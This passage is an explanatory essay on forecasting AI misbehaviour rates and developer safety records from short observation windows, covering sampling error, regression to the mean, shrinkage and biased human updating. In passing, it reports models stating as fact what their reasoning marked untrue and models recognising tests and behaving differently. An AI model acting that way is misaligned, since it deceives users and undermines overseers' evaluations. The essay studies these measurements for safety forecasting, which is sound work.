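# Forecasting AI behaviour and developer safety records from short observation windows

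## What is forecast, and why short windows mislead

AI safety forecasting means estimating from past observations how often something will go wrong later. The forecasts mainly concern models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and developers, the companies that build and run them. These models answer millions of people and give a small share of them false, abusive or dangerous answers. A developer's safety record consists of its incidents, the commitments it has kept or broken, and the grades outside reviewers give it over a period. In both cases the evidence usually comes from a short observation window, such as a few days of use, a few thousand test prompts or half a year of news reports.

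Forecasts from a short window can mislead because they treat what happened in the window as a fixed property of the model or the company. Suppose a tester reads one answer from each of 10,000 conversations with a new model and finds 3 bad ones. The tester might reasonably forecast that the model will misbehave at a rate of 3 in 10,000 over the coming months. Similarly, if a developer has had 3 publicly known incidents in the past six months, someone might reasonably forecast 3 more in the next six. Both forecasts assume that the window shows how the model or company will always behave.

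The invented model's rate of 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000, is well within the range measured for a real model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the rates ran from about 2 per 100,000 responses (the model reasoning that it was in a test) to 322 per 100,000 (the model presenting as fact something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning). The paper defined its forecast target as the share of responses showing each behaviour between the 7th and the 21st day after release. A forecast is hard to check afterwards if it doesn't state the behaviour, population and period.

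### The basic terms

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred. For the model, the exposure is 10,000 answers, and the rate of bad ones is the prevalence of the behaviour. For the developer, the exposure might be six months or the number of conversations its products handled in that time. The choice matters because if usage doubles while the rate per conversation stays the same, incidents per month double.

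The 10,000 conversations are a small sample of all the conversations the forecaster cares about. The rate in the sample can differ from the rate in all of them purely because of which conversations the tester happened to draw, and this difference is called sampling error.

A forecaster usually has an estimate in mind before looking at the sample. Statisticians call this estimate the prior, and the estimate revised in light of the evidence the posterior. A sensible prior often comes from the base rate, which is the average across a reference class of comparable models or developers. Suppose twenty comparable models averaged 60 bad answers per 100,000. A forecaster who then sees a rate of 30 per 100,000 in a small sample should settle on an estimate between the two, and this pull back towards 60 is called shrinkage. Choosing the reference class takes judgement, so small laboratories with few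 users would be a poor choice for a company that serves hundreds of millions.

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 per cent chance, about 20 per cent of them happen, and the rates she predicts match the rates later measured. Judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated requires many forecasts.

### Chance

Suppose the model's true rate is 30 bad answers per 100,000 conversations, so that batches of 10,000 contain 3 on average. Only 22 per cent of batches would contain exactly 3. One in five would contain one or none, and a little under one in five would contain five or more. The same probabilities apply to the developer's incidents if they occur independently and at a steady average of three per half-year. The company would then have at most one incident in one half-year out of five, even without improving.

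Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to put a size on this. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a vast, unseen population of possible questions. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample's rate and the population's, is then

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed rate and n the number of answers. With p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000 it comes to 0.00017, so the tester has found 30 per 100,000 give or take 17. The customary 95 per cent range, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from −4 to 64. A negative rate is impossible. The range rests on an approximation that needs more than three failures to work properly, and small counts call for other methods.

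The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so four times as many conversations halve it. A million conversations with 300 bad answers would give the same rate of 30 per 100,000, with an error of less than 2 per 100,000.

That improvement depends on the answers being independent, and often they are not. Answers to ten questions about one passage, or to fifty messages from one persistent user, tend to go wrong together. Miller compared the simple formula with one that allows for such groups, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the error was about three times what the simple formula gave. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics questions in many languages, it was nearly twice as large. Error triples when a sample shrinks to a ninth of its size, so if the 10,000 conversations were grouped as tightly as the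 DROP questions, they would give about as much precision as 1,100 independent ones.

A test score can also seem more certain than it is because people are unclear about what it measures. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a system's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the broader set of similar questions. Forecasters nearly always want generalized accuracy, but it is less certain because the choice of test questions is partly luck. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak.

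### Mismatch

Even the wider figure concerns questions similar to those in the test, and real users may ask something else. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that it selected because they had previously led models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced unsafe harassment content on 21 per cent of the relevant prompts, but Williams and colleagues found that the rate in ordinary traffic was 63 per 100,000, more than 300 times lower. For extremist content, the prompts produced no unsafe answers, while ordinary traffic produced 4.6 per 100,000. The prompts can still be a good stress test, but they are a poor sample of what users will meet. Williams and colleagues add that tests and use also diverge because test suites cover too few kinds of use and because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

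More data of the same kind does not fix this problem, as surveys of vaccine uptake show. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Indian adults in 2021 with the official vaccination count. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 responses and overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with about 2,700 responses and a more careful design, was off by 14 points. The larger survey also had narrower margins of error, so anyone relying on them would have put more trust in the less accurate estimate.

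Statisticians express this loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate overall, counting both bias and chance. With an average error of 37 points, 25,000 responses are equivalent to a random sample of at most about two people. The smaller survey, with an average error of 14 points, is equivalent to a random sample of at most about thirteen.

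Forecasters can reduce mismatch by using evidence from the conditions the forecast is about, or at least from a wide range of conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates why with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent on average. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. A passenger setting off into foggy mountains needs to know how the car does on winding roads and in fog, which the average doesn't show. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, which act as well as answer. Predicting their behaviour across many situations takes extensive evidence from a large variety of situations, particularly since a few serious lapses can change one's whole view of how safe an agent is. For the invented model, the tester would probably learn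 more from a thousand conversations that mirror real use than from another 100,000 from the same batch of test prompts, provided that the behaviour is common enough to turn up in a thousand. A behaviour that occurs 30 times per 100,000 conversations usually would not, so a forecaster needs a sample that is both large and similar to real use. One way to get such a sample is deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations with the new model.

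The developer's record may also mislead, because it includes only the three incidents that became public. If the company discloses little, another year of press coverage will have the same gaps as the first. An outside audit or legally required reports could reveal incidents that the press missed.

### Change

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), inferring a model's behaviour in use from a test requires a large enough sample, inputs that represent real use, and robustness beyond the items tested. A test that meets all three requirements in June could still mislead about September if the model or the company changes in between.

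Misbehaviour rates also change while a single model is deployed. During that time, developers rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and adjust the product in other ways. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates week by week and compared the variation within each model's deployment with the change from one model to the next. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger, but for the categories that moved most, new models brought the larger changes. Williams and colleagues warn that prompt updates complicate this comparison. Whatever caused the changes, a rate measured in one fortnight was an uncertain guide to the same product's rate in another.

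Fresh observations reduce this error, as do measurements at several dates and knowledge of what the company has changed. Old observations can make it worse, even as they reduce the effect of chance. Suppose a forecaster finds three incidents in a developer's last six months, too few to forecast from, so she looks back two years and finds eight. Chance affects the larger count less, but two years ago the company had different models, probably different safety staff and far fewer users, so the count partly reflects conditions that have since changed. The OpenAI team faced a similar choice about which past conversations to use for its forecasts. It used a long period of traffic to get better coverage, but later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

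### Why windows are short

Forecasters often cannot wait for more evidence, because the model's successor is released first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. In 2026 it examined how long each leading model had stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then held the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

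Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. People also keep using models that have lost the top place. Still, OpenAI's releases have come at a similar pace. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.1 came out 14 weeks after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 followed 4 weeks later, GPT-5.4 12 weeks after that, and GPT-5.5 after another 7 weeks.

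A large developer can collect plenty of conversations in a short window, but the window still covers only a few weeks of use. OpenAI's researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.1's four weeks, enough to measure a rate of 30 per 100,000 to within about 4 per 100,000. But those weeks began in mid-November, so they cannot show how people use the model during school examinations in June. Outsiders have too few conversations as well as too few weeks. Incidents are rarer than bad answers, whoever is counting. At a rate of three incidents per half-year, a seven-week spell at the top would contain 0.8 incidents on average, and about 45 per cent of such spells would contain none.

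### The same model, or its successor

Because models are replaced quickly, people also regularly use evidence about one model to judge another. Forecasting how an existing model will behave in new conditions is a different task from forecasting how its replacement will behave.

In the first task the model stays fixed and the circumstances vary. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, identifies two separate unknowns: which conditions the model will meet, and how its behaviour in them will differ from its behaviour in the tests. A forecaster may be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other. Someone with access to the traffic logs knows what users ask, but someone who has studied the model closely may be better at predicting how it will respond to an odd request. If the model is still available, a forecaster can study the second unknown directly by running the model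 on new cases.

Until people outside the company can run a new model, its predecessor's record is only one member of the reference class. It may be the best member, but the new model has been trained differently and may have new tools. OpenAI's measurements, reported by Williams and colleagues as responses per 100,000 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, give an idea of how well a rate carries over from one model to the next.

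| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The harassment rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each figure comes from about 200,000 conversations, so chance would typically shift a rate of 32 by about 4, too little to explain the rise. The changes varied by category. Hate also rose, but the self-harm rate hardly changed and help with violent wrongdoing fell by nearly half.

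Nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model give 27 such comparisons, and in 13 of them the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The invented model gives 30 bad answers per 100,000, so a change smaller than that would leave its successor's rate between 20 and 45. If its developer's releases behaved like OpenAI's, this would happen only about half the time, even if the tester had measured the original rate perfectly.

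## Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. It happens whenever chance affects the result. The model with the worst score on a safety test is usually both less safe than average and unlucky, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur in full. A forecaster who assumes the score will repeat will therefore tend to predict too much misbehaviour from that model, and too little from the model with the best score. To correct for this, a forecaster needs the average of the group and an estimate of how noisy the test is.

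### The formula

Suppose testers give a group of models the same test. Each score has two parts:

measured value = lasting value + noise

The lasting value is the average score the model would get if it took the test infinitely many times, with new questions each time. The noise is the difference between the model's score on one test and that average, and it is due to chance. It averages zero, is unrelated to the lasting value, and is independent from one test to the next.

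The best straight-line forecast of a second score from a first has a slope equal to the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the first. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) The two scores share only the lasting value, so their covariance is the variance of the lasting values. The variance of the first score is that same variance plus the variance of the noise. The slope is therefore the reliability, r:

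r = variance of lasting values / (variance of lasting values + variance of noise)

forecast = mean + r × (observed value − mean)

If models' lasting values have a standard deviation of 4 points and the test has a standard error of 3, the variances are 16 and 9, so r = 16/25 = 0.64. When a model scores 10 points worse than average, 3.6 of those points were probably bad luck, and the forecast for a retest is 6.4 points worse than average.

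A model that scores 10 points below average has probably had some bad luck, even if nobody saw any. Among other possibilities, it may really be 10 points worse and have had no luck either way, or it may be 6.4 points worse and have lost 3.6 points to chance. If real differences between models and the effects of chance both follow a bell curve, the second combination is about three times as likely, because models that are really 10 points worse than average are so rare.

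The forecast of 6.4 is an average over many such models. Individual retests would scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and about one in six would be worse than the first test.

### How reliable AI measurements are

The most direct way to find r is to test every model twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) that when both sets have the same spread, regression to the mean is logically equivalent to a correlation below 1. When each model is tested more than twice, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which has the same meaning.

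Some AI tests are highly reliable. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, gave eight models 20 fresh draws of questions each and found an intraclass correlation of 0.949. At that reliability, a model that scores 10 points below average would be expected to score about 9.5 points below average on a new draw. Scores from AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored the same answers 50 times, and their intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77, so error made up 42 per cent of the variance in the first judge's scores and 23 per cent in the second's.

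Averaging several scorings divides the variance of the noise by the number of scorings. Averaging four scorings by the noisier judge would raise 0.58 to about 0.85. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured the effect of repeating whole safety audits with an automated tool called Petri. On the noisiest of Petri's 1-to-10 scales, the typical deviation for safe models fell from about 1.5 points with one run to 0.4 with nine.

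Repeating a test can't remove the luck in which questions it contains. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated how much this limits the benefit of repetition for a test of code writing. It reported intraclass correlations, which measure how closely repeated runs of a single model agree, from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model. At 0.95, further runs add very little.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the group. If the models in the worked example had differed by only 1 point instead of 4, r would have been 1/10, and the model that scored 10 points worse than average would have been forecast to score only 1 point worse than average. The same test can therefore be reliable for separating strong models from weak ones but nearly useless for ranking the best five.

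### Galton's families

The term goes back to 1886, when Francis Galton compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the same scale as the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height was 68¼ inches. Children deviated from it, on average, by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so couples 3 inches above average had children about 2 inches above.

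Galton thought that children inherit partly from remote ancestors, whose average is that of the whole population, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution as water dilutes wine. But his own table also shows regression in the other direction. Men 3 inches taller than average had mid-parents who were only about 1 inch taller. Parents don't inherit from their sons, so dilution can't explain this. An imperfect correlation produces regression whichever measurement comes first. (The fraction is one-third in this direction because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.)

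Heights in the population Galton studied stayed as varied from one generation to the next despite regression. Half of the people were within 1.7 inches of the average. When children were grouped by their parents' height, each group's average was closer to the population average than the parents were, but half of the children in each group were within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. Combining the variation between groups with the variation within them gives 1.7 inches again. Tall parents had somewhat shorter children on average, while parents of medium height had enough very tall and very short children to replace the extremes.

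The same is true of the models in the worked example. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on both tests. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.2, because nobody can tell in advance which of the middling models will have unusual luck next time. A good set of forecasts is less spread out than the results, but this doesn't mean that the models are becoming more similar.

### Eighteen batting averages

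A forecaster often has only one set of scores and must estimate r from it. This is possible because the number of test questions determines the size of the noise. If the observed scores have a variance of 25 and noise accounts for 9, lasting differences account for the other 16. James and Stein's 1961 estimator builds on this idea.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried it on baseball. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league players (the share of official turns at bat that end in a hit) after each player's first 45 turns in the 1970 season, and predicted the averages for the rest of the season. They rescaled the averages so that the noise had a variance of 1, and calculated how much weight each player's own record deserved:

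weight = 1 − (k − 3) / V

Here k is the number of players and V is the sum of their squared distances from the group average. If luck alone separated the players, V would be about k − 1, or 17. It was about 19, so lasting differences explained little of the spread. The weight on each player's own record was 0.209, so each forecast moved almost four-fifths of the way from that record to the group average of about .265.

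| Player | First 45 turns | Forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The total squared error on the rescaled data was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken forecasts, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players. One group of 18 is a small trial, and a different group might have given a smaller gain. But Efron and Morris (1977) explained that with three or more players, shrinkage has a lower expected error than using the separate averages, whatever the players' true abilities. This mathematical guarantee covers the total error for the group, so an individual forecast can still get worse, as Clemente's did slightly.

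The 1975 paper also shows what to do when some measurements are noisier than others. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had 29 per cent more cases than expected for its inhabitants' ages, but with a standard error of 30 points. The second-highest city had 21 per cent more, with a standard error of 4. After shrinkage, the first city was 3.5 per cent above expectation and the second was 19 per cent above. In the same way, a bad score from 200 test conversations should move further towards the average than the same score from 20,000.

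### Picking the best or worst of many

People usually make forecasts about models that stand out in a ranking. Buyers look at the top and journalists often look at the bottom, and the more models there are, the more luck affects the scores at both ends. In the worked example, the worst of 20 models would score 9.3 points below average on a typical test, with 3.4 of those points due to bad luck. The worst of 100 would score 12.5 points below average, with 4.5 due to bad luck. Luck accounts for 36 per cent of the gap in both cases. If the 20 models were all equally good, the worst would still score 5.6 points below average, entirely because of bad luck.

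Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect at the top of AI leaderboards, where statisticians call it the winner's curse. For each of 14 benchmarks, they split the tasks in half at random, used one half to pick the best model and scored that model again on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The winner's first score was 2.38 percentage points too high on average. Halving a test makes it noisier, so the inflation on a full leaderboard should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4.

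To correct a full leaderboard, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets of its tasks, ranked the models on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to match the size of the full test. In the split-half trial, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had tied at 79.2 per cent, and the correction lowered both to 78.3. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points due to luck. The largest correction, 3.86 points, was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that a test needs about four times as many tasks to halve the inflation in the top score. These benchmarks measure ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety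 scores, including the lowest, which chance tends to make too low.

Selection is harder to correct for when it is hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could contribute. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Readers who see only the published score can't work out how much to shrink it unless they know how many versions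 the developer tried.

### The regression fallacy

People who don't expect regression tend to invent a cause for it. Kahneman and Tversky describe a flight school where psychologists had persuaded the instructors to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. The instructors later objected that pilots usually did worse after high praise for a difficult manoeuvre. They were right about the decline, but it would have happened without the praise. A pilot's performance varies from one attempt to the next and real progress is slow, so a more ordinary attempt usually follows an exceptionally good one.

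An instructor who shouts after an exceptionally bad attempt usually sees improvement, and may credit the shouting. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that, by chance alone, people tend to be rewarded for punishing others and punished for rewarding them. When they put this problem to psychology graduate students, none suggested regression as the explanation.

Developers can make the same mistake with a safety fix. Suppose the model that scored 10 points worse than average gets more safety training and then scores 5 points worse than average. Its score was forecast to improve by 3.6 points without any training. The other 1.4 points of improvement are well within the scatter of 3.8, so the retest is weak evidence that the training worked. Road engineers face the same difficulty in judging the effect of a speed camera put up after an unusually bad year.

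A developer can correct for regression to the mean by comparing the retrained model with others that scored equally badly and received no extra training. If there are none, the developer can test the model a second time before retraining it, and measure the improvement from the second score. Nobody picked the model because of its second score, so luck is as likely to have raised that score as lowered it.

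### When the rule misleads

The formula moves a forecast towards an average, which may be the wrong one. In an earlier experiment, Galton used seeds picked from a nursery's bag. Large seeds produced offspring smaller than their parents and small seeds produced larger ones, as he would later find with people, but the offspring converged on a size well below the bag's average and closer to the average for self-planted seeds. Forecasts shrunk towards the bag's average would therefore have been too high. A reference class made up only of famous models may be unrepresentative in the same way.

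Clemente's forecast was too low for a similar reason. He had been an exceptional hitter in earlier seasons, so the average of 18 assorted players was a poor starting point for him. Efron and Morris also tried a version of the method that limits how far any one estimate can move. It gave Clemente .334, much closer to his eventual .346, and also reduced the group's total error. A forecaster who knows something that sets a model apart, such as its developer's long record, should use a more suitable average or shrink the estimate less.

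The average can also move. OpenAI's rates of sexual content averaged 70 per 100,000 over GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Shrinking GPT-5.2's rate of 89 towards that average would have given a forecast below 89 for GPT-5.4, whose actual rate was 110. When a whole group is drifting, the forecast should start from the average expected at the later date.

Individual models also change, and their successors differ from them, so forecasts need more shrinkage. If the lasting values of old and new models have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, the weight in the worked example falls from 0.64 to 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.45. The forecast for the successor of the model that scored 10 points worse than average would then be about 4.5 points worse than average.

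Very reliable measurements regress little toward the mean. OpenAI's harassment rates for the same four models had a variance of about 280, of which sampling error accounts for only about 28. This gives a reliability of roughly 0.9, though four models are too few to estimate it precisely. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 32 per 100,000, and the forecast for a second sample from the same weeks would be about 34. A forecast for a different fortnight needs more shrinkage because week-to-week changes also count as noise.

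Finally, a group may contain two groups with different averages. Suppose half the models in a test have had safety training and average 90 points, while the other half have not and average 60. Within each half, the spread of lasting values and the noise are the same as in the worked example. A model without safety training that scores 65 is above the average for its half, so its forecast is 60 + 0.64 × 5, or 63.2. A forecaster who pooled all the models would use their joint average of 75 and predict a slight rise, to 65.4.

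## Why predictions from brief evidence are too extreme

People who forecast by intuition rarely allow for regression to the mean. They tend to make the forecast as extreme as the evidence, so a model that makes a terrible first impression gets a terrible forecast, even if the impression comes from one afternoon's use. This puts the forecast further from the base rate than the evidence justifies, and the error is worst when the evidence is weak. But people often react too little to strong evidence, or to many small pieces of evidence that point the same way.

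### Matching the forecast to the impression

In their 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of people the same descriptions of college freshmen. Each description was five adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "hard-working", that a counsellor had supposedly chosen after an interview. One group judged the descriptions themselves, estimating what percentage of the class would sound more able. The other group predicted how the students' grades would rank at the end of the year.

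The predictions were almost as spread out as the judgements. They should have stayed closer to the middle of the class, because a counsellor can misjudge a student in one interview and a student can change in a year. The typical subject's predictions had a standard deviation of 24.0 percentile points, against 25.7 for the judgements. With paragraph-long reports instead of adjectives, the figures were 21.4 and 22.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kahneman and Tversky also report a master's thesis by Beyth, in which subjects read an account of a single practice lesson by a student teacher. The subjects' predictions of the teacher's competence five years later were as extreme as their ratings of the lesson.

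Another experiment varied the reliability of the evidence. Three groups predicted the grade averages of ten imaginary students from the same percentile scores, one per student, but the experimenters told each group that the scores measured something different. For the first group, the score was the student's rank on the grade average itself, so they only had to convert one scale to another. For the second, it came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could score quite differently after a bad night's sleep. For the third, it came from a test of sense of humour, which was only loosely related to grades.

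The first group's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.91 grade points and the second group's 0.87, so the second group treated test scores it knew to be unreliable almost as if they were grades. The third group's predictions were less extreme, at 0.69, but still spread widely enough to imply a correlation of about 0.7 between humour and grades. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence, and a high score on a test of ability resembles high grades equally whether or not the test is reliable.

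Experience doesn't necessarily stop people from making predictions that are too extreme. Officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army's officer school knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and the candidates' results at only 0.2 to 0.4. To be as accurate as possible, their predictions should have varied only 20 to 40 per cent as much as the final grades. But in more than 200 cases, the grades they predicted varied about as much as the final grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

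Even irrelevant evidence can lead people to ignore a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky told some subjects that a group of 100 men contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. When subjects knew nothing else about a man, they sensibly put the chance that he was an engineer at 30 or 70 per cent, depending on which figures they had been given. But when they read that a man called Dick was able, motivated and popular, which has no bearing on his profession, the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent.

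People can also be more confident in predictions that are less accurate. Subjects trusted their predictions more when they came from two closely related tests than from two unrelated ones, although the unrelated pair gave more information. Similarly, three safety tests that share most of their prompts will usually agree, and a forecaster may give their agreement too much weight. Subjects were also more confident in extreme predictions than in moderate ones, even though extreme predictions tend to miss by more.

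Most of these subjects were volunteers who made a few predictions and never learned the results. People can do better with practice and quick feedback. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, cite weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as the forecasters said they would. Someone forecasting the behaviour of AI models gets far fewer attempts and may wait months for each result.

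### Weak and strong evidence

Most laboratory studies of how people revise probabilities have found that they underreact to new evidence. If people simply ignored reliability, they would overreact to evidence of every kind. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed that these studies had nearly always used fairly strong evidence, so they tested weak evidence as well in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

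The researchers showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, which a computer had picked with equal probability. One deck held more spades and the other more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions, and participants estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. For example, if spades make up 55 per cent of the green deck and 45 per cent of the purple deck, a spade has a 55 per cent chance of coming from the green deck. The researchers used 16 different proportions, so the correct probability for the more likely deck ranged from about 50.5 to 95 per cent. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $100 bonus.

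The researchers measured strength in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A card worth 50 per cent has a strength of zero, and one worth 90 per cent has a strength of 2.2. On this scale the average response followed a simple curve:

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. A card worth 55 per cent has a true strength of 0.20 and a perceived strength of 0.88 × 0.20^0.76, or 0.26, so people read it as worth about 56.5 per cent. A card worth 90 per cent has a perceived strength of 1.6, so people read it as worth about 83 per cent. They overreacted to cards worth less than 64 per cent, treating the weakest as more than twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to stronger cards.

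The error on a 55 per cent card amounts to treating the evidence as 1.3 times as strong as it is, though it may look trivial. Someone who follows a stream of weak news makes this error with every item, so her opinion swings back and forth more than it should.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern as a form of shrinkage. People can easily tell which deck a card favours but have only a rough idea of how strongly. They therefore pull their estimate of its strength towards that of typical evidence, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. In the model, β is the reliability of their estimates on a logarithmic scale. People should shrink the forecast towards the base rate instead of shrinking the strength of the evidence towards its usual level.

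The explanation implies that people who better understand how strong the evidence is should make smaller errors, and they did. The pattern was weaker among participants who scored well on a test of careful reasoning, and it weakened with practice.

Because the card problem is artificial, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after it scored or missed. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about the result, and fans gave it about 1.6 times the weight it deserved. They gave a basket in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of the weight it deserved. The correct answers came from a statistical model of past games, so this comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

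### Betting and share prices

Larger stakes don't remove the pattern either. Augenblick and colleagues looked for it in more than 5 million betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events, and in prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's value depends on the index's level on a fixed date, so its price gives an idea of what traders expect.

Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so the researchers used a test that doesn't require it. They measured how much a probability p moves by adding up its squared changes, and measured uncertainty as p(1 − p). If someone weighs evidence correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

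Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 per cent, where uncertainty is 0.25. She sees evidence that justifies a forecast of 60 per cent, then learns the result. If she moves to 60 per cent, her average movement, measured as the squared change in her forecast, is 0.01 at the first step and 0.24 at the second, for a total of 0.25. If she overreacts and moves to 70 per cent, the two steps average 0.04 and 0.25. The total of 0.29 exceeds her initial uncertainty because she has to make a large correction down to zero 40 per cent of the time, rather than the 30 per cent her forecast implied.

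In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news is weak, and too little later on, except that hockey prices departed from this pattern at the very end. Option prices also moved too much until about ten days before the options expired, and too little after that. These results are less direct than those from the experiments, because time remaining is only a proxy for the strength of the news, and neglecting base rates can also make prices move too much. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, but adjusting the option prices for this made little difference.

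### Neglecting the amount of evidence

Ten conversations that point the same way should usually change a forecast more than one does, but people tend to underestimate how much the number of conversations matters. In 1992, Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, which includes how much of it there is. They found that people pay too little attention to weight.

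Suppose a careless model fails 60 per cent of test items, a careful one fails 40 per cent, and a tester thinks the model being tested is equally likely to be either. If it fails four items out of four, the probability that it is the careless one is 84 per cent. If it fails 12 out of 20, the probability is also 84 per cent, because the eight passes cancel eight of the failures and leave four. The two results are equally strong evidence of carelessness, even though four out of four looks more damning.

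In another part of their card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues confirmed that people react less to several cards than to a single card that provides the same total evidence. This underreaction was much the same for weak and strong evidence. When participants could buy evidence, they bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. If testers behave similarly, they may spend too much on small, uninformative tests and then underreact to the combined results.

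Participants also gave base rates more weight in these experiments than in Kahneman and Tversky's. In a second card experiment, the starting probability was a half, a third or a quarter, and participants gave it nearly its full weight. They neglected it mainly when the card was strong evidence. They could see the number of decks in front of them, which may have made the starting probability harder to forget than the proportion of engineers in a story. Writing the base rate down beside the evidence may therefore help a forecaster.

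Whether people overreact to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast a future outcome. Participants underreacted to the information when inferring the state and overreacted when forecasting the outcome. Deciding whether a model is careless is an inference about a hidden state, while predicting how often it will fail next month is a forecast.

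*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) proposes an explanation of when people overreact to evidence and when they underreact. The strength of evidence usually depends on several features, and people start from the strength they have learned to expect, then adjust too little for the features they neglect. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card experiment. If they neglect several, they may react too much to a feature they do notice, and so overreact to strong evidence too. The paper's experiments supported this explanation.

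### One alarming transcript, or twenty mildly worrying ones

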